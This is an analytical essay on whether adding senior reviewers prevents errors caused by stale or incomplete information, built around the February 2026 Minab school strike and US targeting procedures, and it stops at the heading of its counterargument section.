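# Senior review and errors from outdated or incomplete information in high-stakes decisions

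## What a senior review stage is and how information goes wrong

A senior review stage is a step at which someone of higher rank must approve a decision that others have prepared and checked. Armed forces have such stages for attacks that carry unusual political or civilian risk, hospitals have them for some treatments, and software companies have them for some releases. Organisations often add one after a grave error, reasoning that a more experienced or more accountable person would have stopped it. Whether that works depends a lot on why the error happened. A better judge may help if the staff judged badly, but if they judged sensibly from an outdated or incomplete record, the senior person will usually be reading the same record.

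Senior review resembles several other checks, and a hospital drug order shows how they differ. A junior doctor prescribes a drug after reading the list of allergies in the patient's chart. A second junior doctor who reads the chart and agrees has made a peer check. If the consultant in charge of the ward must sign the order before the nurse gives the drug, the hospital has a senior review stage. A pharmacist who asks the patient about her allergies instead of relying on the chart makes an independent check, which uses a source or method the earlier checks did not use. A committee that reviews last month's prescriptions for mistakes carries out an audit after the event, which may prevent future errors but comes too late to stop an error in this order.

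A reviewer's rank is separate from their independence. A first-year nurse can check the chart independently by asking the patient, whereas a consultant who signs after only reading the chart adds nothing but rank. A consultant who asks the patient adds both. Requiring the consultant's signature does not determine whether she will ask the patient or just read the chart.

### Four faults in the information

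Some records are wrong from the start. For example, a clerk types house number 17 on a delivery order when the customer said 71, and the address looks ordinary to everyone who handles the order afterwards. The manager who approves the delivery can notice the mistake only if the address is implausible (the street has twelve houses, say) or if she happens to know the customer. Experience helps a little, since senior people often have a better sense of what looks odd.

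Stale information was right when someone recorded it but has since become wrong. For example, a teacher plans a school trip using a list of food allergies that parents filled in last September, but one pupil developed a nut allergy in January. The head teacher who approves the trip can notice the date on the list, if it has one, and ask for a new list, but she cannot tell from the old one which child's allergies have changed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, points out that factories, depots and barracks also change use quietly over months or years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026 that relies on unnamed officials, some US targeting data for places that had long been a low priority, such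 as Syria, turned out in the mid-2010s to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on targets there.

A correction may exist in a system that does not feed the decision file. A patient tells her family doctor that she has stopped taking a blood thinner, and the doctor notes it, but the hospital's separate system still lists the drug. The surgeon's information is now both stale and incomplete. Information is incomplete when the decision file lacks a relevant fact, whether nobody has the fact or someone has it and did not pass it on. A more senior surgeon with the same file would see nothing wrong. She might catch the error by going outside the file, either because her post gives her access to both systems or because she has learned to distrust the hospital's list and calls the family doctor. A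 similar gap has been reported in the military. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that at least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to the official targeting database.

An override is a decision to proceed despite a recorded warning. For example, a mechanic writes on the job sheet that the brake pads are below the safe limit, and the shift manager, with the customer waiting, releases the car anyway. A more senior reader of the same file, such as the garage owner, has a real chance of catching the problem because the mechanic's note is on the job sheet. She may still decide as the manager did, since the same customer is waiting and some overrides are right. If the manager sends her a summary without the note, she again has incomplete information.

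Except for overrides, these faults all tend to produce what can be called a shared-source error, which is an error in a record that every reviewer relies on, so they all miss it.

### False approval and false rejection

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. False approval is approving a proposal that should have been refused, and false rejection is refusing or delaying a sound one. Sound proposals show some of the same signs of trouble as bad ones, so a reviewer who starts refusing on weaker signs will stop more of both. Delay counts as false rejection because a review that takes a week holds up every sound proposal in the queue for a week.

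Bad information worsens the trade-off between approving unsound proposals and refusing sound ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsound. Ten of those show visible signs of trouble, and the reviewer catches them. The other 10 rest on stale records that look current, which leaves 990 clean-looking files, 980 of them sound. If she refuses one in ten of these files, she will on average refuse 98 sound proposals and 1 unsound one. If she refuses one in five, the figures are 196 and 2. The ratio stays at 98 to 1 however strict she is, because nothing in the files distinguishes the sound proposals from the unsound ones. To reduce both errors at once, she needs information that does, such as a new photograph.

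Military planners face this trade-off under time pressure. *Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on the subject, says that commanders facing a target that has just appeared should weigh the risks to non-combatants and of friendly fire against the risk of attacking too late or losing the chance to strike. The balance also depends on the kind of war. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's general doctrine on targeting, says that a commander in a major campaign may accept more risk to civilians to hit an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the risk of collateral damage may call for slower, more detailed coordination.

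### How a planned target reaches approval in US doctrine

The same doctrine lays out the approval path for a planned target, one that the military already knows about and has scheduled for attack. Much of the detail comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction on how staff should develop and check a target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the instruction's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies". The doctrine and the standards are written rules, which are weaker evidence of what staffs actually do. The Air Force's doctrine cites a later edition of the standards, and the Pentagon revised the general doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it.

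The path starts with an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input. As the Los Angeles Times reported, the April 2026 revision still treats MIDB as the authoritative source because its replacement is years behind schedule. A basic entry records an object's identifier, location, function code and value to the adversary. In the controlled part of the database, only the organisation responsible for a subject may create or alter entries, and other analysts send it change requests to review. This keeps out unverified material, but it also means that a correction has to wait for one person to send it and another to accept it.

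Any command, service or agency may then nominate the object as a possible target. Staff put the intelligence, planning and legal material in an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages built around the entry. The command runs a quality check before the object goes on the list of candidates.

**Target vetting** checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff standards list four agencies as the usual participants: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises in maps and imagery. They normally have 10 working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if the command asks for an expedited answer. Each agency compares the target folder with its own intelligence and votes to concur, concur with comments, not concur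 or abstain. An agency should abstain if it has no expertise or intelligence of its own on the target.

A fictional sample folder in the standards shows what vetting can catch. In a vote dated 2012, the imagery agency agrees with the choice of a missile target but asks the staff to relabel an "Unidentified Area" on a 2008 graphic as a "Recreation Area" and to add it to the collateral damage considerations. Vetting can be an independent check as long as at least one agency brings material that the author of the entry did not use. An agency that wrote the entry and checks it against the same reports adds no new information.

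Commanders may skip vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against that in 2016, writing that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated". In 2018 they described it as optional, for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible dual use, and argued that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. An agency can object to warn the commander about risk and uncertainty, but the commander may override the objection and order the strike.

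**Target validation and legal review.** Validation checks that a proposed target serves the commander's aims and may lawfully be struck. The joint force commander is responsible for it and can delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. A legal adviser first gives that officer a recommendation on the law of war and any restrictions. Validation happens twice, once to admit the target to planning and again to clear it for attack. The lawyer assesses whether the military may attack the kind of object the folder describes, so the legal advice can be sound even if the description is wrong. Just Security similarly concludes that a legal review of the Minab target that relied on the stale classification would not have revealed the error.

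Planners match weapons to targets, estimate the collateral damage and draft a ranked list, which the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes. Under the 2018 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff condense each target's folder into a target brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. The most senior person thus tends to get the shortest version, and a doubt in a vetting comment reaches the commander only if staff keep it each time they condense the material. As a partial safeguard, the doctrine says the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again before the decision, especially if considerable time has passed since validation.

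If the expected collateral damage exceeds the limits for the theatre, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, which is a senior review stage in the full sense. But staff estimate the damage partly from what they already believe about the target, so a civilian building listed in the database as a barracks may never seem sensitive enough to refer to them.

The rules also require each command to limit how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. A target that passes the limit comes off the list and should be vetted and validated again before it returns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the commands set the limit, but recommended rechecking aimpoints, the exact points at which weapons are directed, every five years. In a recheck, an analyst uses current imagery to confirm what the structure is and what it does. Between rechecks, staff should monitor targets continually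 but repeat the vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in function. With a long limit, a building that changes use soon after a recheck could keep its old label for years unless someone notices the change.

On the day of the attack, staff should again confirm that the locations of planned targets are accurate and that striking them would still serve the objectives. Afterwards they assess the damage, how well the weapons performed and the harm to civilians.

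AI models go through a similar process, though procedures differ between developers. Staff test one or more checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and write up the results. The write-up goes through internal reviewers to an executive or committee for release sign-off, the formal decision that the model may be deployed inside the company or to the public. The write-up can also become outdated, for instance if training continues after the tests.

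### Three positions

One response to such errors is to add a senior reviewer. The argument is that someone with more experience, a wider view and personal accountability will ask questions that the staff did not. Another response is to add no reviewer, because someone reading the same file will probably miss what earlier readers missed, and the extra step takes time and may lead everyone else to check less carefully. A third is to have someone of any rank recheck the information against a fresh source shortly before the decision.

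## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the south of the country, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US planners had listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military, although a fence had separated the school from the neighbouring base for about ten years. US staff reportedly reviewed the building several times in those years, which suggests that extra reviews can miss such an error.

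### The inquiries and the death toll

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry pointed to US forces (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Video from Iranian state media also appeared to show Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the compound, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). US Central Command (Centcom) conducted the attack. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a full investigation and put an Air Force general from outside Centcom in charge. The general submitted the findings in April.

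The Pentagon has not published its conclusions, although a White House spokesperson said on 10 March that it would release a full report, as Amnesty International USA noted. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that they meant to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that cites unnamed sources. On 27 November the Spanish news agency EFE reported that the Pentagon was still withholding its conclusions, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but that may achieve little while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

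As of early July, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had not started its routine analysis of the Minab strike. After a notable strike, the DIA almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence as the third phase of a battle damage assessment. Three sources told CNN that nobody had ordered this phase for Minab (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The official attributed the delay since April to the need for further inquiry, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

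In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. News reports differ slightly on its legal conclusion. According to ABC Color, the mission found that the attack may have been a war crime, while *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, says the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was one. The mission said the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Cooper linked the impact to a US attack when he testified to the House in May.

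Counts of the dead vary. In July, Aydogan (2026), writing for the Turkish agency Anadolu, cited Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. But Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives the Iranian authorities' final toll as 168 people of all ages, with at least 95 wounded, so the earlier reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. EFE's breakdown gives the same total: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A letter of 13 July from Kirsten Gillibrand and other senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120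 of them children. The number of children is therefore fairly well settled at 120 or slightly more, but the number of adults is less certain.

Even the number of missiles is in dispute. In early July, an Associated Press article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed it among the unknowns. Bloomberg later reported two Tomahawks, while the Tehran Times describes three separate strikes.

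### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its report, so most of what is known about the US side comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and a few other outlets. The changes to the site are better established because anyone can look at commercial satellite images.

In 2013 those images showed the school and the base in a single compound. Straight Arrow News reported that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's analysis of the images found that the walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the school operated openly, with 403 pupils by the time of the strike, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business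 listings.

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the analyst typed a remark into a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, and that the information never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times also cites an earlier New York Times account in which an analyst noticed that the building looked like a school and told one other person. It is not publicly known whether the analyst also sent the organisation that owned the entry a change request, which could have corrected it.

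Over the following years, staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". His letter draws on the press reports, so it is not independent evidence.

How these repeat reviews were done matters a lot to whether another reviewer would have helped, but almost nothing about them is public. If the reviewers only reread the existing entry, they all relied on the same label and would have missed the same error, and a more senior reviewer would have had little to work with. If they looked at new images and still let the label stand, they misread the images, or perhaps they too left remarks somewhere that did not feed the database. In that case, a more senior reviewer would have had a fair amount to work with.

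The reported age of the imagery leaves a similar doubt. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Both reports can be true, since an entry may have a label from one year and an image from another. A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the play markings had appeared, so if the reports are right, the image on file may already have shown a school labeled as a military site. Reviewers could still have missed it. The former military officials who spoke to Albergotti said that people without older and newer photos to compare would have had little reason to doubt the target, and a wall inside a military compound is not unusual.

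### MIDB and MARS

The official database was still MIDB, although the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". The DIA is responsible for MIDB and its delayed successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which should automate more of the work of updating entries. For now the military uses both.

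MARS might not have helped even if it had arrived on time. CNN's sources said that the older intelligence came from both databases, so a record in the newer system was not necessarily more recent. The analyst's remark was in a third system. If that system had been linked to the database, the remark could have reached the target folder, but someone would still have had to read it and act on it.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places US forces should not attack. A planner who checks a target against the no-strike list may therefore be comparing two parts of one database. If the school's entry called it a naval facility, the school was presumably missing from the no-strike list for the same reason, and the check would have found no match.

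The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about the mislabelled school. A spokesperson said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources, including imagery, intercepted signals and human informants.

### The last weeks before the strike

As the war approached, analysts began updating the Iranian records but did not finish. They reportedly started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones, such as the Minab compound, for later. That order makes sense for catching targets that have moved, since a missile launcher can leave in an hour, but it works badly for catching buildings whose use has changed.

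In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy ranked high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old label, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs for planning and command. Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such a list in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

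Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though the officials could not explain where that expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Some staff therefore seem to have relied on a check that no one had agreed to perform.

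In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people instead of AI for the strike, saying that analysts had either missed the school or failed to put it in the database. That fits reasonably well with Bloomberg's later account. People made the labeling error, and too much trust in software may have helped it go uncorrected until the attack.

CNN's report of 7 July is more damaging to the commanders. Three people familiar with the decisions said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed rechecking, and that senior commanders approved some strikes despite them. Two of the three said that the commanders did so for "expediency" while rushing to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the school strike. Aydogan quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info." Officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If the sources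 are right that ignoring alerts contributed to the school strike, the record for the Minab site presumably had one.

This is hard to reconcile with the Bloomberg account. If alerts about old records were visible, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to produce them. Perhaps the people who relied on Maven did not see the alerts, or a general warning about the records' age led staff to assume that the software would catch any specific problem. The unpublished investigation may settle this. For now, the claim that commanders knowingly set warnings aside depends on three anonymous people and one news organisation.

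### What is unknown about vetting

Target vetting was the stage most likely to expose the error. Former senior intelligence officials told Bloomberg that vetting would include reviewing any new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The doctrine, revised in April 2026 after the strike, still calls vetting an "optional process", but one of the officials called it "unthinkable" for a commander to skip it for the opening day of a campaign.

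The Los Angeles Times also reported that Centcom vetted targets before the operations against Iran. It remains unclear whether the vetting covered the Minab site and, if so, when it happened and how each agency replied. The date matters because a vote from 2015, for example, might have been correct at the time. It also matters whether any agency consulted something newer than the entry, such as a recent photograph.

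Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before an attack and send anything odd to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. They did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison at Minab. The software could easily have found the new walls, but only if a reviewer had first noticed something odd, which a reviewer with an old picture and a matching label might not have done. No civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

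Lawyers and operational commanders normally take part as well, but they too would have judged the site by its label.

### Would one more senior approver have caught it?

Whether senior review could have caught the error depends on what was wrong with the entry. There is little sign that it was wrong from the start, since the compound housed a Revolutionary Guard base and the school building stood inside it in 2013. The building may already have been a school by then, in which case the military label was too broad for that building from an early date. A senior approver would have had no easy way to tell, because a naval facility inside a naval compound looks plausible.

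Stale information was the central fault, and the approver's chance of catching it depended on what the file showed and how long she had to read it. A date on the image or the entry might have prompted her to ask for a new photograph. An experienced officer is perhaps more likely than a junior one to ask, and has the authority to get the photograph quickly. But she would have had many other files to review. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take one person 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. An approver with that workload has to rely on summaries unless something singles out the few files that need more time. The Minab file probably looked much like hundreds of others, many of them also old.

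The information was also incomplete, because the file lacked the 2019 remark. The approver's rank would have helped only if they had looked outside the file, for example by asking the imagery agencies whether anyone had ever questioned the site. That is a good question, but a four-star officer cannot ask it a thousand times. An assistant with access to both systems could have searched for the remark, and a person of any rank could have searched the web for the address. The staff also had misplaced faith in Maven. An approver who asked what had checked the age of the record might have discovered that nothing had, but a senior officer from the same command could easily have shared the staff's assumption.

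The alerts are the best argument for adding another approver because, according to CNN, there was a written warning to read. But senior commanders had already reviewed the site, and they set the warnings aside to move faster. Someone above them would have had the same warnings, if staff had passed them on, and would have been closer to the source of the hurry, the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault. A senior person outside the chain of command, with no stake in the timetable, might have decided differently.

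Such a person would still have had to decide what to do with the flagged targets. An alert about an old record shows that nobody has checked it lately, and most old records of military bases are probably still correct. Refusing every flagged target would have spared the school, but it would also have removed an unknown number of real bases from the list, which commanders would have counted as false rejections. It would have been more sensible to recheck the flagged sites before striking them. Gillibrand and her colleagues point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there was time to recheck some of them. It is hard to say how many, because nobody has published how many opening targets carried an alert. The North Korean update, which covered several thousand targets, took far longer than a few weeks.

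## The case for adding a senior reviewer

In a July 2026 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the Pentagon for a concrete plan to prevent another strike like the one on Minab. An obvious option is to have one more senior officer approve each target. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) describe the instinct behind such rules: on important questions, "we are often reluctant to delegate the decision making authority to any single individual".

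A senior reviewer could help in four ways. She may catch errors that earlier reviewers let through, learn things that the department preparing the file does not know, and refuse a proposal that a junior officer would not dare to stop. Staff may also prepare better because her name will be on the decision. Each benefit can occur without the others, and they address different faults in the information.

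### A second screen

The screening argument is that every reviewer lets some wrong proposals through and a second reviewer will reject some of those, so fewer wrong proposals get through if both reviewers must approve.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) turned this into a simple model. Proposals are either good or bad. A reviewer approves a good one with probability $p_1$ and a bad one with a smaller probability $p_2$, and passes on only a yes or a no, even if she knows more. A proposal needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy but only one approval in a polyarchy, as when a borrower whom one bank turns down tries another. If each of $n$ reviewers approves with probability $p$, a proposal passes a hierarchy with probability $p^n$ and a polyarchy with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Hierarchies therefore approve fewer bad proposals than polyarchies do, but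 reject more good ones.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that each reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. One reviewer would approve 10 wrong proposals and 931 sound ones. If two reviewers must both approve, a wrong proposal passes with probability 0.5², or 0.25, and a sound one with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, so 5 wrong and about 884 sound proposals pass. If either reviewer's approval is enough, 15 wrong and about 978 sound proposals pass.

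Adding a second reviewer who must agree thus stops 5 wrong proposals and loses about 47 sound ones. This pays off if a false approval does more than about 9.3 times as much harm as a sound approval does good. In Sah and Stiglitz's notation, a hierarchy of two beats a polyarchy of two when

$$\alpha x_1 p_1(1-p_1) < (1-\alpha) x_2 p_2(1-p_2)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of good proposals, $x_1$ the average gain from a good one and $x_2$ the average loss from a bad one. The same inequality settles whether two reviewers who must agree do better than one.

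They explain the condition by asking what to do when two reviewers disagree. If a disputed proposal is still worth approving on average, one approval should be enough and the second review is unnecessary. In the example, the reviewers would disagree on about 93 sound proposals and 10 wrong ones, so the odds that a disputed proposal is sound are 9.3 to 1, which is where the break-even figure comes from.

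Each further reviewer is harder to justify, because fewer wrong proposals remain to catch while the loss of sound ones hardly shrinks:

| Reviewers who must all agree | Wrong approvals | Sound approvals | Break-even harm for the last reviewer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 931 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 884 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 840 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 798 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 758 | 63.9 |

The last column gives the harm of a false approval as a multiple of the benefit of a sound one. If that multiple is 100 and reviews cost nothing, the best number of reviewers is five, even though they would refuse 222 of the 980 sound proposals. So the model can justify extensive review where false approvals are catastrophic. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of levels of review falls as reviews become more expensive or proposals improve.

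The break-even for a second reviewer depends heavily on how many proposals are wrong. If only 2 of the 1,000 were wrong, it would rise from 9.3 to about 95. A recent disaster shows that an organisation's process can fail, but one disaster among 1,000 targets is weak evidence of how often it fails. The harm in the calculation is an average over all wrong proposals. Most people would put the harm of destroying a full school at far more than 95 times the benefit of hitting one more barracks, but many wrongly listed targets may be empty buildings, which would lower the average.

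A false rejection may also lose less than the whole value of the proposal. A barracks that an approver refuses to strike on Monday will usually still be there on Wednesday. If a refusal only delays a sound proposal, and the delay reduces its value by a tenth, the break-even falls to about 0.9. But a second review also delays the proposals that pass. If refusals are final and the wait reduces the value of each of the 884 approved sound proposals by 1%, the break-even rises to about 11. With a 10% reduction, it rises to about 27. Sah and Stiglitz note that losses from delay are greatest in a hierarchy, since its reviewers work one after another. Planners of the first day's strikes on Iran wanted to paralyse its military before it could respond, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times report, so they would have seen delay as a serious loss.

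An appeal route can recover some of the sound proposals that were wrongly refused. Sah and Stiglitz consider organisations with several separate hierarchies, where approval by any one of them is enough. In the invented example, sending each proposal refused by one pair of reviewers to a fresh pair results in about 9 wrong and 971 sound approvals. This is better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it takes about 2,150 reviews instead of 1,000. In the model, screening becomes perfect with enough such layers, and only the cost of the reviews limits how many can be added.

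All these results depend on the reviewers erring independently, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to reject a wrong proposal the first one approved as any other wrong proposal. That is plausible if the first reviewer was tired or careless, but much less plausible if both reviewers read the same outdated record and make a shared-source error.

Appointments can also weaken independence. Sah and Stiglitz compare an organisation in which two decision-makers each pick their own successor with one in which the top person picks both. When the top person picks both, the successors are more likely to be either both competent or both incompetent. A senior reviewer who chose the officer below her may therefore be a poor safeguard precisely when that officer is weak.

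The model also assumes that reviewers are equally able, and this gap matters more for the choice between a senior reviewer and a peer. Under that assumption, a second captain would improve the figures as much as a general would. The general is the better choice only if she is a better judge or brings something else. If she rejected 70% of the wrong proposals that reached her and 3% of the sound ones, she would leave 3 wrong and 903 sound approvals, and the break-even would fall from 9.3 to 4. Experience might produce such a difference when the file shows signs of trouble, but it is hard to see how it would when the file looks normal.

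### A view across departments

A senior person may be a better reviewer than a peer because she can draw on more of the organisation. This assumes that one department sometimes holds a fact that would stop another's proposal, and that someone above both can obtain it. If so, adding her to the process can supply missing information that rereading the file would not.

The Minab strike gives this argument some support. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told Bloomberg the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions, with a series of missed opportunities to prevent it. An analyst had recorded the changes to the site, other staff held the official entry, and the planners had the timetable. Someone who could see all three would have had a better chance of connecting them.

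A senior reviewer might also have noticed that the civilian-harm team had not seen the file. She could have found this out in minutes by asking which of the usual reviewers had not seen it. Civilian-harm teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and develop less risky ways to strike. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Hegseth then cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a handful of the posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the missing review at Minab on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. It is unclear whether the team would have caught the error.

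Sah and Stiglitz offer a theoretical reason to expect a senior person to look for information beyond the file. They consider the objection that a hierarchy can always copy a polyarchy by letting subordinates decide. They reply that a right to intervene brings an obligation to do so when circumstances call for it, and therefore a need to gather the necessary information. A general who may stop a strike cannot easily claim afterwards that checking was someone else's job. Sah and Stiglitz left these incentives and duties for later analysis, and gathering the information is a burden as well as a benefit.

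A senior reviewer with authority over several departments may still not know which of them has the missing fact. Either analysts need a way to report doubts to her, or she needs to know whom to ask. In a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the senator asked the Pentagon what formal procedures it has for analysts to report concerns about potential targets, and for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern. If no such procedures exist, a senior approver will learn of an analyst's doubts only by luck.

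Commanders also rely on software to give them the wider view. Admiral Cooper said in a video message that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster, and that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). He was talking about people and software rather than senior and junior officers, but the argument for a senior reviewer divides the work in the same way, with others assembling the material and a leader judging it. That leader can see across departments only what the material includes, and at Minab it left out the analyst's remark.

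### The power to refuse

Some wrong proposals go through even though someone involved doubts them. A junior officer who holds up a strike may annoy her superiors and damage her career, while a senior officer has more protection and the formal authority to say no. If this is right, a senior reviewer will reject some proposals that a junior officer would have doubted but let through.

A senior reviewer can prevent errors just by acting on doubts that the first reviewer wrote down. Suppose that the single reviewer in the invented example recorded doubts about 4 of the 10 wrong proposals she approved. A senior reviewer with no special skill could refuse those 4, leaving 6 wrong approvals. But the first reviewer will have recorded doubts about some sound proposals too. If there are 40 of those, refusing every doubtful proposal rejects 10 sound ones for each wrong one stopped, which is slightly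 worse than the ordinary second screen. The senior reviewer does better if she uses her authority to demand an answer to each doubt before deciding.

In US targeting, the commander already has the power to refuse a target, while the agencies that vet it do not. Adding an approver above the commander helps if pressure keeps the commander from using that power.

Minab complicates this argument. If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders who set aside the warnings about old records had enough rank to refuse but did not. Rank can protect someone against pressure from subordinates and peers, but not from the superiors who set the timetable.

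A defender of senior review could reply that the approver should have no responsibility for the timetable. That would probably make refusals more common, but if people blame her for every false approval and nobody notices her false rejections, her safest policy is to refuse anything that looks slightly odd. The power to refuse improves decisions only if the person who holds it cares about both errors. Sah and Stiglitz assume all reviewers have the same objectives and differ only in their judgements. *Human Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making* (1992) extends the analysis of hierarchies and polyarchies to people whose interests may differ, which is closer to the position of a safety officer and a commander with a deadline.

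### A name on the decision

Making a named senior approver accountable for a decision could reduce the number of wrong proposals that reach any reviewer. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, emphasises that people's errors depend on the time and effort they put into a decision, including the effort of choosing what information to extract. Staff may put in more effort if they expect a named superior to question them, and she has more reason to question them if she will have to answer for the result.

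Better preparation could be worth more than the screening itself. Suppose it corrects 10 of the 20 wrong proposals in the invented example, making them sound. Even if the senior reviewer then approves everything the first reviewer passes, the organisation ends up with 5 wrong and about 940 sound approvals. That is as few wrong approvals as two strict reviewers left without the better preparation, and more sound approvals than one reviewer left. If she also screens as strictly as the first reviewer, 2.5 wrong and about 893 sound approvals remain, and the break-even for adding her falls from 9.3 to about 5.

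A senior reviewer would not need to read every file. She could question staff about 20 files chosen at random, which at ten minutes each would take less than three and a half hours. If staff cannot predict which 20 she will pick, they have a reason to prepare all of them. Her questions will affect how they prepare more than her signature will. If she always asks how old the latest image is, staff will check the dates and order new images where they can. If she asks mainly about the expected military effect, they will work on that part of the file and may not replace an old image.

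Preparation helps most with outdated information that carries a date, because staff can see what needs replacing. It helps less when the missing information is a remark in another department's system, since even diligent staff may not know the system exists. Preparation also takes time, which was short before the attack on Iran. A stricter approver might therefore have received better-organized files with the same old intelligence.

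The four arguments also have different kinds of support. The screening result follows mathematically from its assumptions. The claim that a named approver improves preparation is about behaviour, and only measurements of what happens when approval moves to someone more senior can settle it. Sah and Stiglitz left incentives out of their 1985 model. Preparation could even get worse if staff relax because someone else will check their work.

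The effect of adding a senior reviewer also depends on whether anyone was accountable before. If a team has been approving its own work anonymously, putting one person's name on the decision is a real change. Staff preparing the Iranian targets already had to prepare for a senior officer, the joint force commander, and requiring a signature above the commander's would have added a second.

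## The case against adding another layer

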